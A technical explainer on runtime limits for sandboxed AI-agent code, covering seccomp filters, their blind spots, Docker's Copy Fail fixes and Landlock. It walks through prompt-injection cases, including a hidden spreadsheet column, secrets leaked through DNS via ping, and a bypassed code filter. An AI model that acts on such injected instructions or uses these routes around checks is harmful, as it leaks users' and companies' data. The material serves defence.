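# Syscall filtering, output validation and other runtime limits on sandboxed agent code

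## What can an attacker still do inside a sandbox that holds?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a task by choosing actions, carrying them out through software tools and reading the results before choosing again. Many agents write and run code, and an attacker may control some of it. Developers therefore run the code in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program and the processes it starts can reach. Even a flawless sandbox leaves the code some access, because code that could reach nothing would be useless. Runtime limits narrow that access through filters on the code's requests to the operating system, limits on network connections, credentials and resources, and checks on the code's output.

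### Processes, kernels and boundaries

A process is a running program together with its own memory. It cannot directly read another process's memory or control the disk and network card, so it must request such operations from the kernel, the core of the operating system, which runs with full privileges. Each request is a system call, or syscall. Programs use syscalls to open files, create network sockets and start other processes. Linux has more than 300 syscalls. On each call, the processor switches to kernel code, which checks whether the process has permission, carries out the request if it does, and returns control to the process. Without syscalls, a program can do little more than arithmetic in its own memory.

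The host is the machine and software outside the sandbox, including the application that runs the agent, and the isolation boundary separates the host from the sandbox. Sandbox products implement this boundary in three main ways, which differ in which kernel handles the code's system calls. In an ordinary container, processes get a private view of files, network and other processes, but their system calls still go to the host's kernel. gVisor, an open-source sandbox, puts a second kernel in between, called the Sentry, which is written in Go and runs on the host as an ordinary program. When sandboxed code requests its process number, the Sentry looks it up in its own table without calling the host's kernel. For other requests, the Sentry does call the host's kernel, but only with system calls from a restricted list. A virtual machine boots a complete guest kernel on simulated hardware, and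 a microVM is a lightweight virtual machine.

In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) ran the same short Python job on five products, all on one Linux server. The job loaded the data-analysis library pandas, and they counted the different system calls that each product's runtime made to the host's kernel.

| Product | Type of boundary | Kernel version visible inside | Different host calls |
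|---|---|---|---|
| daytona | Container | 6.8.0-100-generic (the host's own) | 62 |
| gVisor | Kernel as an ordinary program | 4.19.0-gvisor (synthetic) | 41 |
| microsandbox | MicroVM | 6.12.68 (guest) | 25 |
| e2b | MicroVM | 6.1.158 (guest) | 13 |
| arrakis | MicroVM | 6.12.8+ (guest) | 8 |

These counts cover only the calls a harmless job needed, and hostile code in a container could try many more. The version column matters more, because any published bug in the host's kernel that an ordinary program can trigger is also exposed to code in the container. The gVisor project describes a workload confined only by Linux's own security features as "only one system call away from host compromise". The project is arguing for its own design, but an attacker under gVisor does have to break the Sentry and then the host's kernel, and the two share no code.

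### How an agent comes to run an attacker's code

The best-known route is prompt injection, in which text that the model reads changes what the agent does. Chhabra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Security*, distinguish a direct form, where the user is the attacker, from an indirect form, where the attacker supplies a web page, document or database entry that the agent processes on an innocent user's behalf. Injection works because language models receive instructions and data in a single stream of tokens, and nothing reliably marks which is which. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences built into the model, and recommends treating the model the way an operating system treats a hostile process. Whether or not the conjecture is true, a sandbox has to cope with the injections that succeed.

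An agent that writes code can easily turn an injected instruction into running code. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* names indirect injection as the primary threat to coding agents, through repositories, pull requests and the instruction files that agents read at startup. Attackers can also use package scripts and downloaded files, which Wang and Zheng (2026) include in their threat model in *Sandlock*, a paper on a Linux sandbox for agents. An installation script can run before any person or model has read it. Alongside hostile cases, Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, lists "benign failure", where a model's mistake or a feedback loop produces the harmful action without an attacker.

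Suppose an outside attacker sends a company a spreadsheet of sales figures, with instructions to the model in a hidden column. An employee asks a data-analysis agent to summarise the file. The agent reads the instructions along with the figures and writes Python that does the analysis but also something the attacker wanted. It runs the code in a sandbox and sends the host application a JSON summary, a chart and a script that the employee can reuse on next month's file.

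Cases close to this have occurred. PromptArmor's *AI in Excel and Google Sheets* describes an attack that made the finance company Ramp's spreadsheet assistant leak confidential financial data without human approval. The flaw became public in February 2026, and Ramp resolved it in March. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* reports a demonstration in which a malicious CSV file was the starting point for an attack on Amazon's code-execution service for agents.

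The threat model therefore assumes that the attacker chooses every instruction the Python process executes and may start further processes. Podala Narasimha makes the same assumption for agents that manage servers: "we grant the attacker the agent". The defender can rely on the host's kernel, the software that sets up the sandbox and the host application until the attacker finds a bug in one of them.

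### What it means for the boundary to hold

An isolation boundary holds when code inside the sandbox affects the outside only through channels that someone granted it. A channel can be a shared directory, a network route, a return value or a share of the processor's time. The code can therefore have unwelcome effects through these channels even when the boundary holds.

gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* shows how a sandbox project applies this in practice. The policy separates issues that cross the boundary from issues that stay within one sandbox. Running code on the host crosses it. So does reading host files that nobody exposed, breaking into a neighbouring sandbox, or crashing the host. Gaining administrator rights inside the sandbox does not, and neither does crashing it, so by default the project assigns no entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities (a CVE number)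 for either. Reading a host directory that the configuration shares with the sandbox counts as intended behaviour. The project even declines to count a case in which the configuration exposes the control socket of Docker, a container manager, and the attacker uses it to start a new container with no sandbox around it. The attacker is out, and gVisor worked as designed.

Name lookups are harder to contain. Before a program connects to a named server, it asks the domain name system (DNS) for its address, and that query can carry data to whoever controls the domain. BeyondTrust (2026) found that the "Sandbox" mode of Amazon's service, which Amazon had advertised as complete isolation, still let DNS queries out, which allowed an attacker to extract data and issue commands. An update of 22 April 2026 reports that data can no longer be extracted this way. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage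 via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes the same gap in the environment where ChatGPT runs Python. Direct connections to the internet failed, but lookups worked because the environment used them in normal operation. OpenAI completed its fix on 20 February 2026.

Whether the boundary held in these two cases depends on whose list of channels one uses. Neither leak required code to run on the host, but the operators had meant to prevent outbound traffic, and under gVisor's policy any leak that the configuration was meant to stop counts as a crossing. It is probably most useful to say that the operators had granted a channel without noticing it. The sandboxing protocol of UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reduces this kind of confusion by classifying tool, host and network isolation separately, so a sandbox can score well on host isolation and badly on network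 isolation.

### Five remaining aims

An attacker confined by a boundary that holds can still pursue five aims, and each calls for a different kind of limit.

| Aim | In the spreadsheet case | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit the kernel | The script makes odd system calls to trigger a kernel bug | System-call filters and kernel access rules |
| Send data out | The script sends the company's figures to the stranger | Limits on network destinations, including name lookups |
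| Use a reachable service or credential | The script finds an access key and queries an internal database | Withholding credentials and closing internal routes |
| Exhaust resources | The script fills the memory or the disk | Caps on memory, processor time, processes and storage |
| Pass harmful output to a consumer | The reusable script carries code that the employee later runs | Write-protected files and checks on output |

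An attacker who exploits the kernel is trying to break out of the sandbox. gVisor's *Security Model* describes the usual pattern: a program opens files or sockets, passes malformed arguments to the kernel, and races threads against each other to reach faulty kernel code. A seccomp filter is a small program in the Linux kernel that allows or refuses each system call by its number and argument values. This reduces the attack surface, which is the kernel code an attacker can reach. The filter does nothing against side channels, which leak data through the physical behaviour of the processor and need no particular system call. gVisor relies on the hardware and the host's kernel to defend against those.

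An attacker doesn't need a kernel bug for the other four aims. A script that reads a permitted file and sends it to a reachable server makes the same kinds of system call as a legitimate script that fetches exchange rates, so a filter that blocked those calls would stop both.

Data leaves when the code can both read something valuable and reach a destination the attacker controls. Limits on files therefore work together with egress control, which limits the network destinations that sandboxed code can reach. In explaining the sandbox in its coding agent Claude Code, Anthropic argues that each is weak alone. Without network isolation, a compromised agent could send out the keys it finds on disk, and without file isolation, it could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

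Attacks that use services or credentials may involve a legitimate destination. As gVisor's *Security Model* points out, an attacker doesn't need to break the kernel if a vulnerable service on the host is reachable over the network. The same is true if a valid key is within reach. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* warns that sandboxed commands in Claude Code can by default read credential files, such as those for Amazon's cloud, until the user adds them to a list of denied paths. In the spreadsheet case, a database that accepts such a key would process queries from the stranger's script just as it processes the employee's. Podala Narasimha's remedy is to run generated code with no such credentials in its environment.

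A faulty script can exhaust computing resources as easily as a hostile one, for example by occupying a processor with an endless loop. gVisor relies on cgroups, the Linux mechanism that caps the resources a group of processes can use, to prevent this. If the operator has set no limits and one sandbox starves its neighbours of processor time, the gVisor project does not consider that a flaw.

An attacker can still cause harm through the sandbox's output, which is anything that leaves it: files, return values, printed text, exit codes and test results. The damage happens outside the sandbox when a consumer (a program, model or person) reads the output and acts on it with its own privileges, perhaps weeks after the sandbox has gone. Trend Micro's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part II* reports that attackers could use weaknesses in agents that run code and accept uploaded documents to insert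 malicious content into files. Two limits apply here. Protected paths are files or directories that sandboxed code may not change, even within its workspace, the directory where the agent may write. Output validation checks the output against stated rules before a consumer uses it.

### Why checks before execution do not bind the code

An application could instead inspect each command before it starts and refuse the dangerous ones. Many agents do this, and it adds little overhead. Claude Code judges a command from its text before running it, and in one mode a second model also evaluates the command, while the operating system enforces the sandbox on the running process and its children. In the spreadsheet case, the command may be `python analyse.py` whether the script draws a chart or searches the disk for keys. Once the script is running, it can start other programs without passing them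 through the check. According to NVIDIA's guidance, attackers often exploit this gap by calling a restricted tool through an approved one.

A check can also fail on a command it recognises. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack in which instructions hidden in a code file led Claude Code to read secrets and pass them to `ping`, a common tool for testing network connections. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data out, but `ping` was not one of them. `ping` looks up the name of its target, so it sent the secrets out in a DNS query.

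Checking the script as well as the command adds only limited protection. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* examines PandasAI, a library that turned users' questions into Python and filtered the code for dangerous operations before running it. NVIDIA's testers bypassed the filter by reaching forbidden functions through other libraries that the permitted ones had loaded. The maintainers later added a check by a language model, which NVIDIA also expects attackers to evade, and an option to run the code in a container. NVIDIA concludes, fairly on this evidence, that filtering code in advance stops opportunists and that isolation is needed against other attackers.

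Wang and Zheng's Sandlock can inspect a program's arguments when the program starts, whichever process starts it. They call this check "not a containment boundary", because hostile code can rename a forbidden tool or write its own version. When Sandlock finds a match, it tightens other rules, for instance by cutting off the network once setup has finished and untrusted code is about to run. Those rules restrict specific operations, such as opening a given file or connecting to a given address, no matter which process attempts them.

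## How does a system-call filter work?

When a program makes a system call, the kernel runs the seccomp filter before the code that carries out the call. If the filter refuses the call, that code never runs, so an attacker cannot reach any bug in it. Kerrisk (2023) explains in *Seccomp*, his training slides, that most programs use only a few of Linux's system calls, so a call that a program should never make may be a sign that someone has compromised the program.

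### From strict mode to programmable filters

Seccomp, short for "secure computing", entered Linux in 2005 with one fixed policy, now known as strict mode. According to rahalkar.dev's *Seccomp-BPF*, its original purpose was to rent out processor time, which meant running strangers' calculations without trusting them. A program in strict mode can make only four system calls. `read` and `write` move data through files and connections that are already open, `exit` ends the program, and `sigreturn` resumes it after it handles a signal, which is an interruption from the kernel or another process. The kernel kills the program if it makes any other call, including `open`, so it must open every file it needs before entering strict mode.

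Strict mode is too restrictive for most software. Python allocates memory and opens library files as it runs, so the script in the spreadsheet case would be killed almost immediately. Strict mode also doesn't limit running time, because an endless loop can run without making system calls. The code can also block most of the signals that might interrupt it. The Linux manual page *seccomp(2)* therefore recommends a timer or a processor-time limit that ends in SIGKILL, a signal that no program can block.

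In 2012, Linux 3.5 added filter mode, in which a program supplies its own policy. Chrome, Firefox and Docker all use it. The policy is a short program for the Berkeley Packet Filter (BPF), a simple virtual machine inside the kernel. BPF dates from 1992 and originally selected network packets. The seccomp developers reused it because filtering packets and filtering system calls both consist of comparing a few numbers and branching on the result. BPF instructions can only jump forwards, so a filter cannot loop and always finishes. It may have at most 4,096 instructions, and the kernel checks that it is valid before installing it. As Kerrisk notes, a filter keeps no record from one call to the next, so it could not allow a program's first two connections and refuse the third.

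### What the filter receives and returns

On each system call, the kernel passes the filter a small read-only record. The right-hand column shows the record's contents when a Python script requests an internet socket.

| Input | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Call number | Which system call the program wants | 41, `socket` |
| Architecture | Which family of processor and call numbers applies | 64-bit x86 |
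| Instruction pointer | Where in the program's memory the call came from | An address in the C library |
| Six argument values | The details of the request | 2 for "internet", then the socket's kind and protocol; three unused |

The filter cannot change any of these values. If an argument is the address of something in memory, such as a file name, the filter receives only the address. A policy could use the instruction pointer to accept calls from only one part of a program. The program could defeat this check by rearranging its memory, so the manual suggests also restricting the calls that do this.

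The filter returns a 32-bit number. The upper half contains an action, and the lower half can hold extra data, such as an error number. The table lists the actions from strictest to most lenient.

| Action | Does the call run? | Effect on the program |
|---|---|---|
| Kill process | No | The kernel ends the whole process |
| Kill thread | No | The kernel ends the thread that made the call, and other threads continue |
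| Trap | No | The thread receives a signal, which the program can handle |
| Error | No | The program receives an error number and continues |
| Notify | The supervisor decides | The program waits for a supervisor, a trusted process outside the sandbox |
| Trace | The tracer decides | A debugger or similar tool can skip or change the call |
| Log | Yes | The kernel records the call |
| Allow | Yes | None |

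If a filter returns any other action value, current kernels kill the process, so a mistake of this kind cannot let a call through.

### Why the code cannot shed its filter

A process installs a filter on itself, normally just before it runs untrusted code. Unless it has administrator rights in its own environment, it must first set a flag called `no_new_privs`, which prevents it from gaining privileges by starting other programs.

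The `no_new_privs` flag prevents an attack on privileged programs. Linux can give a new program more rights than the process that started it. Set-user-ID programs, for example, run with their owner's rights, often the administrator's, whoever starts them. Some later call `setuid` to drop those rights before doing anything risky. If an attacker could start one under a malicious filter, the filter could make `setuid` return 0, which means success, without running it. The program would then continue with administrator rights, and the attacker might trick it into doing damage. Once a process has set `no_new_privs`, any set-user-ID program it starts gains no extra rights for an attacker to exploit.

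According to the Linux kernel documentation's *No New Privileges Flag*, child processes inherit the flag and no process can unset it. In the spreadsheet case, the flag also stops the stranger's script from becoming administrator through a bug in a set-user-ID program. It does not remove rights the process already has.

Child processes inherit the filter, and it stays in force when a process replaces itself with another program, so the script can't escape the policy by starting a shell. Linux has no operation for removing a filter.

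A process can have several threads, or separate strands of execution, and a filter attaches to the thread that installs it. If a library has already started other threads, they remain unfiltered unless the installer asks the kernel to cover them all. Because threads share memory, an attacker who controls a filtered thread could probably make an unfiltered one carry out forbidden calls.

A process can add more filters if its existing ones permit the call that installs them. The kernel then runs every filter on every call and applies the strictest answer. Suppose a container's filter allows internet sockets, but the agent's launcher, running inside the container, installs a second filter that refuses them with an error. The script gets the error when it tries to open one, even if it installs a third filter that allows everything. If two filters both return errors, the program receives the error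 number from the newer one. Each filter adds a little time to every call, and the filters on one thread can contain at most 32,768 instructions in total.

### A worked example

Suppose in the spreadsheet case a trusted launcher starts Python, loads pandas, and opens the spreadsheet and the output files. It then sets `no_new_privs`, installs a filter on all threads, and runs the script the model wrote. The filter below uses the 64-bit call numbers in Chromium's *Linux System Call Table*.

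```
if the architecture is not 64-bit x86:
    kill the process

if the call is read (0), write (1), close (3), fstat (5),
               mmap (9), munmap (11), connect (42) or exit (60):
    allow

if the call is socket (41) and its first argument is 1 (local):
    allow

otherwise:
    refuse with the error "operation not permitted"
```

`fstat` reports a file's size and other details, while `mmap` and `munmap` obtain and release memory. A local socket connects processes on the same machine. A real Python process would need more calls, but the logic would be the same. Four calls show how the rules apply.

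| The script tries to | The filter receives | Rule that applies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the spreadsheet | 64-bit, call 0 | List of allowed calls | The kernel reads the data |
| Create an internet socket | 64-bit, call 41, first argument 2 | Last rule | Error |
| Open a file of access keys | 64-bit, call 257 | Last rule | Error |
| Open the same file through the 32-bit interface | 32-bit, call 5 | Architecture check | The kernel kills the process |

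The script needs to read the sales figures to analyse them, so the filter has to allow `read`, which the attacker can then use too. Allowing `write` so the script can save the chart also lets the attacker put anything into the output files.

The socket rule stops the script from connecting to the stranger's server. An ordinary DNS lookup also needs an internet socket, so the script cannot leak the figures through lookups unless a service on the machine performs them for it. The filter has to act when the script creates the socket, because `connect` passes the destination as a pointer to memory that the filter cannot read. Local sockets remain available, so the script can still query a database that accepts connections through a local socket it can reach.

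The filter keeps the script from reading keys on the disk by refusing its attempts to open files. These attempts arrive as call 257, `openat`, because current versions of the C library use that call even when a program asks for `open`. The filter refuses the call whatever the path, so the script could not open a harmless file of exchange rates either. The launcher therefore opens the necessary files in advance.

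The last rule also blocks `execve`, which starts another program, and `recvmsg`, through which a cooperating process could pass the script an open file. It blocks every call that the policy doesn't mention, so the script can run less of the kernel's code and is less likely to reach a bug in it.

### Why the filter checks the architecture first

A 64-bit x86 processor can also run 32-bit programs, and Linux gives them a separate entry point with its own call numbers. 64-bit processes can use it too. Call 5 is the harmless `fstat` in the 64-bit interface, but the Naval Postgraduate School's *Linux System Call Table* lists it as `open` in the 32-bit one. Call 11 releases memory in the 64-bit interface but is `execve` in the 32-bit one, according to a table by the security-training site W3Challs.

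Without the architecture check, the filter in the example would find the numbers 5 and 11 on its list and allow the calls. The script could then open the file of keys and start other programs, both of which the policy was meant to prevent. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* calls omitting this check the biggest pitfall in using filters and tells developers to "Always check the arch value!"

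The kernel's developers made a similar mistake in strict mode. NVD's *CVE-2009-0835 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, records that Linux 2.6.28.7 and earlier versions mishandled a process that used the other interface's calls. Evans (2009) explains in *CESA-2009-004* that a 64-bit process, for example, could call the 32-bit `chmod`, which changes a file's permissions, by using the number that strict mode permits for returning from a signal. Evans considered the impact very limited because strict mode permits so few numbers. A filter for Python permits many more, so the same mistake would let an attacker reach more system calls.

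Linux has a third interface on these processors, x32, whose calls have the same architecture value as ordinary 64-bit calls but an extra bit set in the call number. The example filter refuses them because the resulting numbers aren't on its list. A filter that listed forbidden calls instead of allowed ones would have to check for both versions of each number.

### Allowlists and denylists

The example is an allowlist, which refuses everything it does not list, whereas a denylist permits anything unlisted. The seccomp manual strongly recommends allowlists because developers must update a denylist whenever Linux gains another dangerous call, and an attacker can often bypass a denylist by making the same request in a different form.

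Denylists are easy to get wrong, even in teaching examples. Kerrisk presents a filter that forbids `open` and `openat`, and notes that it still allows `creat` and `open_by_handle_at`. The rahalkar.dev guide presents a filter that forbids `write` except to standard output and standard error, and claims that it blocks any attempt to leak data by writing to a file or network socket. The claim is wrong because the filter allows every other call, including `writev`, `pwrite64` and `sendto`, which can also send data to files or sockets.

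Argument values cause a similar problem. The filter receives the first argument of `socket` as a 64-bit value, but the kernel uses only the lower half. If the upper half isn't zero, a denylist that compares the whole value with 2, the code for an internet socket, can therefore miss a request for one. An allowlist that requires the whole value to be exactly 1 refuses the same request.

An allowlist can break legitimate code after a harmless change. In version 2.26, the standard C library, glibc, switched from `open` to `openat`. A filter that permitted `open` but not `openat` would have stopped unchanged programs from opening files once they used the new library. The manual warns that testing may miss such failures in rarely used parts of an application. The rahalkar.dev guide describes denylists as more practical for complex applications, where it is hard to list every necessary call. That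 argument is reasonable when developers are trying to limit the damage from an unknown bug in their program, but it is much weaker for an agent's sandbox, where the attacker may choose every instruction and needs only one dangerous call that the denylist omits.

### Killing the process or returning an error

Killing the process ends an attack at the first forbidden call and leaves clear evidence, because the parent process can detect that the kernel killed its child for a bad system call. But legitimate programs sometimes make a call just to test whether the system supports it, and killing them for that loses their work. In the spreadsheet case, the employee would get no chart. Killing only the thread is often worse, since the rest of the process may continue in a corrupt state.

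An error gives the program a chance to recover. A script that cannot download current exchange rates might use the ones in the spreadsheet instead. The attacker's code can also keep running and try other calls. Legitimate code that doesn't check for errors may misbehave in ways that are hard to trace back to the filter.

The error number a filter returns for a blocked call can decide whether a program works. Programs create processes and threads with `clone` or the newer `clone3`. A filter can check the options given to `clone`, but `clone3` puts them in a structure in memory that the filter cannot read. *seccomp* (Berrangé, 2021), a change to Docker's default policy, made `clone3` return error 38, "not implemented", so that programs fall back to `clone`, whose options the filter can check. Error 1, "not permitted", would not have triggered the fallback, because it suggests that the call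 exists but the program may not use it.

For most unlisted calls, Docker's *profiles/seccomp/default.json* returns error 1. The default profile that AlmaLinux packages with its container tools returns error 38 instead. Error 38 probably helps programs that try a new call first and fall back to an older one, but it can mislead a developer into looking for a missing kernel feature when a policy blocked the call.

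### Docker's default profile

Docker applies a default filter to every container unless the user chooses another or turns filtering off. The default profile is an allowlist that blocks only about 44 of more than 300 system calls. Docker describes it as "moderately protective while providing wide application compatibility". The same profile has to suit databases, compilers and web servers, so it permits any call that ordinary programs are likely to need.

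Docker gives a reason for each significant system call it blocks. Some reasons concern things a container shares with its host, and others concern kernel code with a poor security record.

| Blocked call | What it does | Docker's reason |
|---|---|---|
| `init_module` | Loads code into the kernel | Containers should not change the kernel |
| `settimeofday` | Sets the clock | Containers have no separate clock |
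| `keyctl` | Manages keys stored in the kernel | Containers have no separate key store |
| `quotactl` | Manages disk quotas | A container could switch off its own limits |
| `perf_event_open` | Measures performance | It could reveal a lot about the host |
| `open_by_handle_at` | Opens a file without using its path | It caused an old container breakout |
| `io_uring_setup` | Sets up queues for reading and writing data | Attackers can exploit its flaws to break out |
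| `socket`, when a program requests the kernel's cryptography | Gives access to cryptographic functions | A kernel flaw lets attackers gain privileges |

If the spreadsheet script runs in a default container, the attacker can't use any of these calls. Several would fail even without the filter, because `init_module`, `settimeofday` and `quotactl` require administrator rights that Docker normally withholds from containers. For those calls, the filter is a backup in case that restriction fails. The filter probably matters more for `io_uring_setup` and `keyctl`, for which Docker mentions no such requirement.

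On kernels older than 4.8, Docker also blocks `ptrace`, which debuggers use to control other processes. Those kernels ran the filter before notifying the debugger and did not run it again. A hostile process could therefore request a permitted call and have a second process replace it with a forbidden one.

The worked example refuses the 32-bit and x32 interfaces, but Docker's profile covers them so that older programs still run. This compatibility limits how strict the profile can be. Docker (2026) reports that version 29.4.3 withdrew a block on one old networking call because the block had broken many 32-bit programs.

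Chrome can use a much stricter policy because its developers control the program they are filtering. According to the rahalkar.dev guide, the processes that display web pages in Chrome cannot open files, create sockets or start programs. They send requests to a more privileged browser process, which handles files and network connections for them.

In a default Docker container, an untrusted script can open any file that the container exposes to it and create internet sockets. A leak usually takes several calls, and the filter checks each one separately. According to the Linux kernel documentation, "System call filtering isn't a sandbox", but sandbox developers can use it to reduce the attack surface. Other mechanisms have to manage "logical behavior and information flow". One example is a Linux Security Module (LSM), a kernel component that checks access when the kernel acts on an object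 such as a file or socket.

A stricter filter doesn't remove the need for these other mechanisms. The example filter allows `read` and `write` on anything already open, so its protection depends on what the launcher left open. If that included a connection to the company's database, the script could use it without making a forbidden call.

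## What can a system-call filter not see?

Programs pass file names and network destinations to system calls as pointers, so a seccomp filter receives only their memory addresses. Watson (2007), in *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers*, calls arguments passed this way indirect, and those passed by value, such as a process ID, direct.

Suppose the filter in the spreadsheet case allowed `openat` so that the script could open a file of exchange rates as it ran. The script could then also try to open the file of access keys, and the filter might receive the same values for both calls.

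| | Opening the exchange rates | Opening the access keys |
|---|---|---|
| Call number | 257, `openat` | 257, `openat` |
| Starting directory | Current directory | Current directory |
| File name | Address 0x7f3a1000 | Address 0x7f3a1000 |
| Mode | Read only | Read only |
| Text at that address, which the filter cannot read | `/data/rates.csv` | `/home/agent/keys` |

When a program opens a file, a seccomp filter can read the memory address of the file's name but not the name stored there. The program chooses that address, so it reveals nothing about the file. The same applies to the name of the program that `execve` starts. A seccomp filter therefore cannot express a policy such as "open only files in this directory" or "connect only to this server".

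### Why reading the memory first invites a race

The kernel's developers deliberately stopped filters from following pointers. The Linux kernel documentation explains that this protects filters from TOCTOU races, in which data changes between the moment a program checks it and the moment the kernel uses it. The threads of a process share memory, so one thread can rewrite a file name while another waits for its system call to finish. A check that reads the name first can fail like this:

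1. The script's first thread asks the kernel to open the file named at a certain address. The name there is `/data/rates.csv`.
2. A checking program reads the name and approves the call.
3. The script's second thread overwrites the name with `/home/agent/keys`.
4. The kernel reads the name and opens the keys.

The check fails because the checker and the kernel read the memory separately. For its own permission checks, the kernel first copies the name into memory the program cannot change, then checks and uses that copy. Direct arguments don't have this problem because they are passed in processor registers, which the kernel saves when the call begins.

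Researchers learned this from older tools that intercepted system calls. In *Traps and Pitfalls*, Garfinkel (2003) recounts mistakes made in building Janus, a sandbox that paused each sensitive call while an ordinary program decided whether to allow it. Because arguments could change after being checked, Janus's developers copied them into kernel memory and made the kernel use the copies. The code for this made up about a quarter of Janus's kernel module.

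Copying the text of a file name did not stop an attacker from changing which file the name referred to. A symbolic link is a file that redirects to another file, and an attacker could change its target after Janus had checked it. Garfinkel considered three rules to prevent this: forbidding links to restricted files, forbidding the creation or renaming of any link, and refusing to open files through links. Each rule missed a case, such as a link that already existed or one in the middle of a path. Garfinkel concluded that forbidding certain calls could not solve the problem in general.

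Janus also made errors because it kept its own records of what the kernel was doing. It recorded the type of each socket when a program created it, but the program could later make the same descriptor (the number by which it refers to an open file or socket) refer to a different socket. Janus then still applied the rules for the original socket's type. Experienced Unix programmers wrote this code, and nobody noticed the mistake until a rewrite several years later. The developers fixed it by getting the type from the kernel each time.

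Watson tested such race attacks against three tools for FreeBSD, NetBSD and OpenBSD, and they succeeded against all three. In one tool, GSWTK, 16 of the 23 applicable policy modules had at least one such flaw. Among the modules Watson describes in detail, the safe ones relied on the call number or the kernel's own record of the process's privileges, which the attacker could not rewrite in memory.

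Faster checks did not stop Watson's attacks, which succeeded every time against both GSWTK and Systrace. GSWTK checked calls inside the kernel and often left a gap of 5,000 to 15,000 processor cycles, at most about five millionths of a second on Watson's machine. Systrace consulted a separate process and left a gap of more than 100,000 cycles. The attacks also worked on machines with a single processor. Some made the tool log a harmless command while the kernel ran another, so even a policy that only recorded events was unreliable. OpenBSD, which shipped Systrace, later counted only one success for it, a sandbox for the part of the remote-login program OpenSSH that runs before a user has logged in.

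Watson considers two better designs. The kernel can do the check itself when it uses the object, or a trusted process can receive the request and perform the operation on the program's behalf. Linux now supports both, and Docker had to adopt in-kernel checks in 2026.

### Copy Fail and Docker's two fixes

On 29 April 2026, researchers disclosed Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), a flaw in the Linux kernel's cryptographic interface. Programs reach this interface through a special type of socket, which Docker's default settings let containers create. An attacker could use the flaw to alter the kernel's in-memory copies of files. Containers share these copies with the host, so the damage could spread beyond one container. The flaw affected kernels going back to 2017, and a working exploit became public before many Linux distributions had a fix.

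Docker first tried to block the socket with its seccomp filter. The type of socket is the first argument of `socket` and is passed directly, so version 29.4.2 could refuse this one type and allow the rest. But Linux has an older call, `socketcall`, which combines several networking operations. Its first argument selects the operation, and its second points to a list in memory that contains the real arguments, including the type of socket. A filter can detect that a program is creating a socket through `socketcall`, but not which type.

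Docker therefore blocked `socketcall` completely. This cut off network access for 32-bit programs written in Go, which always used `socketcall`, and for programs that relied on older versions of the standard C library. It also broke networking in software such as Steam's server tool and Wine, which runs Windows programs. The developers had assumed that only old programs still needed `socketcall`, because Linux had offered 32-bit programs the separate `socket` call since version 4.3. Users could restore `socketcall` with their own filter, but that also reopened the attacker's route, even to 64-bit programs, because they can use the 32-bit interface.

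In version 29.4.3, Docker allowed `socketcall` again and moved the rule into two Linux Security Modules, AppArmor and SELinux. It kept the filter's rule on `socket` as a second layer.

| Request | Filter in 29.4.2 | Filter in 29.4.3 | AppArmor or SELinux in 29.4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic socket through `socket` | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Cryptographic socket through `socketcall` | Refuses | Allows | Refuses |
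| Internet socket through `socketcall` | Refuses, which breaks 32-bit programs | Allows | Allows |

The second fix depends on the host. According to the release notes in NewReleases' *moby/moby docker-v29.4.3*, the SELinux rule works only if the administrator turns on an option that is off by default. On a host with no active security module, the route through `socketcall` stays open until someone installs the kernel update, which Docker calls the real fix.

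The filter in the spreadsheet example would have blocked both routes, since it allows only local sockets and kills any process that uses the 32-bit interface.

### Why security modules can decide where filters cannot

Both `socket` and `socketcall` lead to the same kernel function, which runs the active LSMs' checks before it creates a socket. By then, the kernel has copied the arguments, including the socket type, from the program's memory. An LSM can therefore refuse one type of socket whichever system call the program used.

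When a program opens a file, the kernel copies the name, follows any symbolic links and finds the file before the LSM checks whether the program may open it. Rewriting the name afterwards has no effect, because the kernel has already found the file.

However, an LSM doesn't replace a filter. The kernel runs some code before it reaches the LSM's check, and an attacker may be able to exploit a bug in that code that a filter would have blocked access to. In Copy Fail, the check on creating a socket came before the program could use the faulty cryptographic code, so an LSM was enough.

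### Landlock's rules and gaps

AppArmor and SELinux normally need an administrator to install their policies. Any process can use Landlock, another LSM, to restrict itself, which suits a coding agent on a developer's own computer. Salaün (2026) explains in *Landlock* that a process first lists the kinds of action it wants Landlock to control, such as reading files or connecting over TCP. Landlock then refuses every action of those kinds unless a rule allows it. It ignores any kind that is not on the list, except moving files between directories.

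In the spreadsheet case, the launcher could list all the file actions and add three rules that let the script read and run anything under `/usr`, read the input directory, and write to the output directory. The script could then open the exchange rates in the input directory but not the keys in the home directory. The rules apply to the directories themselves, not to their names, so the script couldn't open the keys through a symbolic link either.

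Child processes inherit Landlock's restrictions and no process can remove them, as with a seccomp filter. A process can add up to 16 sets of rules, and an action must satisfy all of them. Landlock's file rules do not cover files that were already open, so the launcher must still close any that the script should not have.

Landlock's network rules apply to port numbers, so a rule can allow connections to port 443, which web servers use, but cannot limit them to a particular server. A rule that lets the script get exchange rates from one website also lets it contact the stranger's website.

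Landlock can also stop sandboxed code from sending signals to processes outside the sandbox or connecting to their abstract sockets, which are local sockets with no file name. Linux gained these controls gradually, so the protection depends on the kernel version.

| Landlock version | First Linux release | New control | What sandboxed code could do before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.13 | Reading, writing, running, creating and removing files | Anything its ordinary permissions allowed |
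| 3 | 6.2 | Shortening files | Empty a file that the rules did not let it write |
| 4 | 6.7 | TCP ports | Connect to any TCP service |
| 5 | 6.10 | Commands to devices | Send any command to a device it could open |
| 6 | 6.12 | Signals and abstract sockets | Signal or contact processes outside the sandbox |
| 9 | 7.1 | Local sockets with file names | Contact services through their socket files |
| 10 | 7.2 | UDP ports | Send DNS queries and other UDP traffic |
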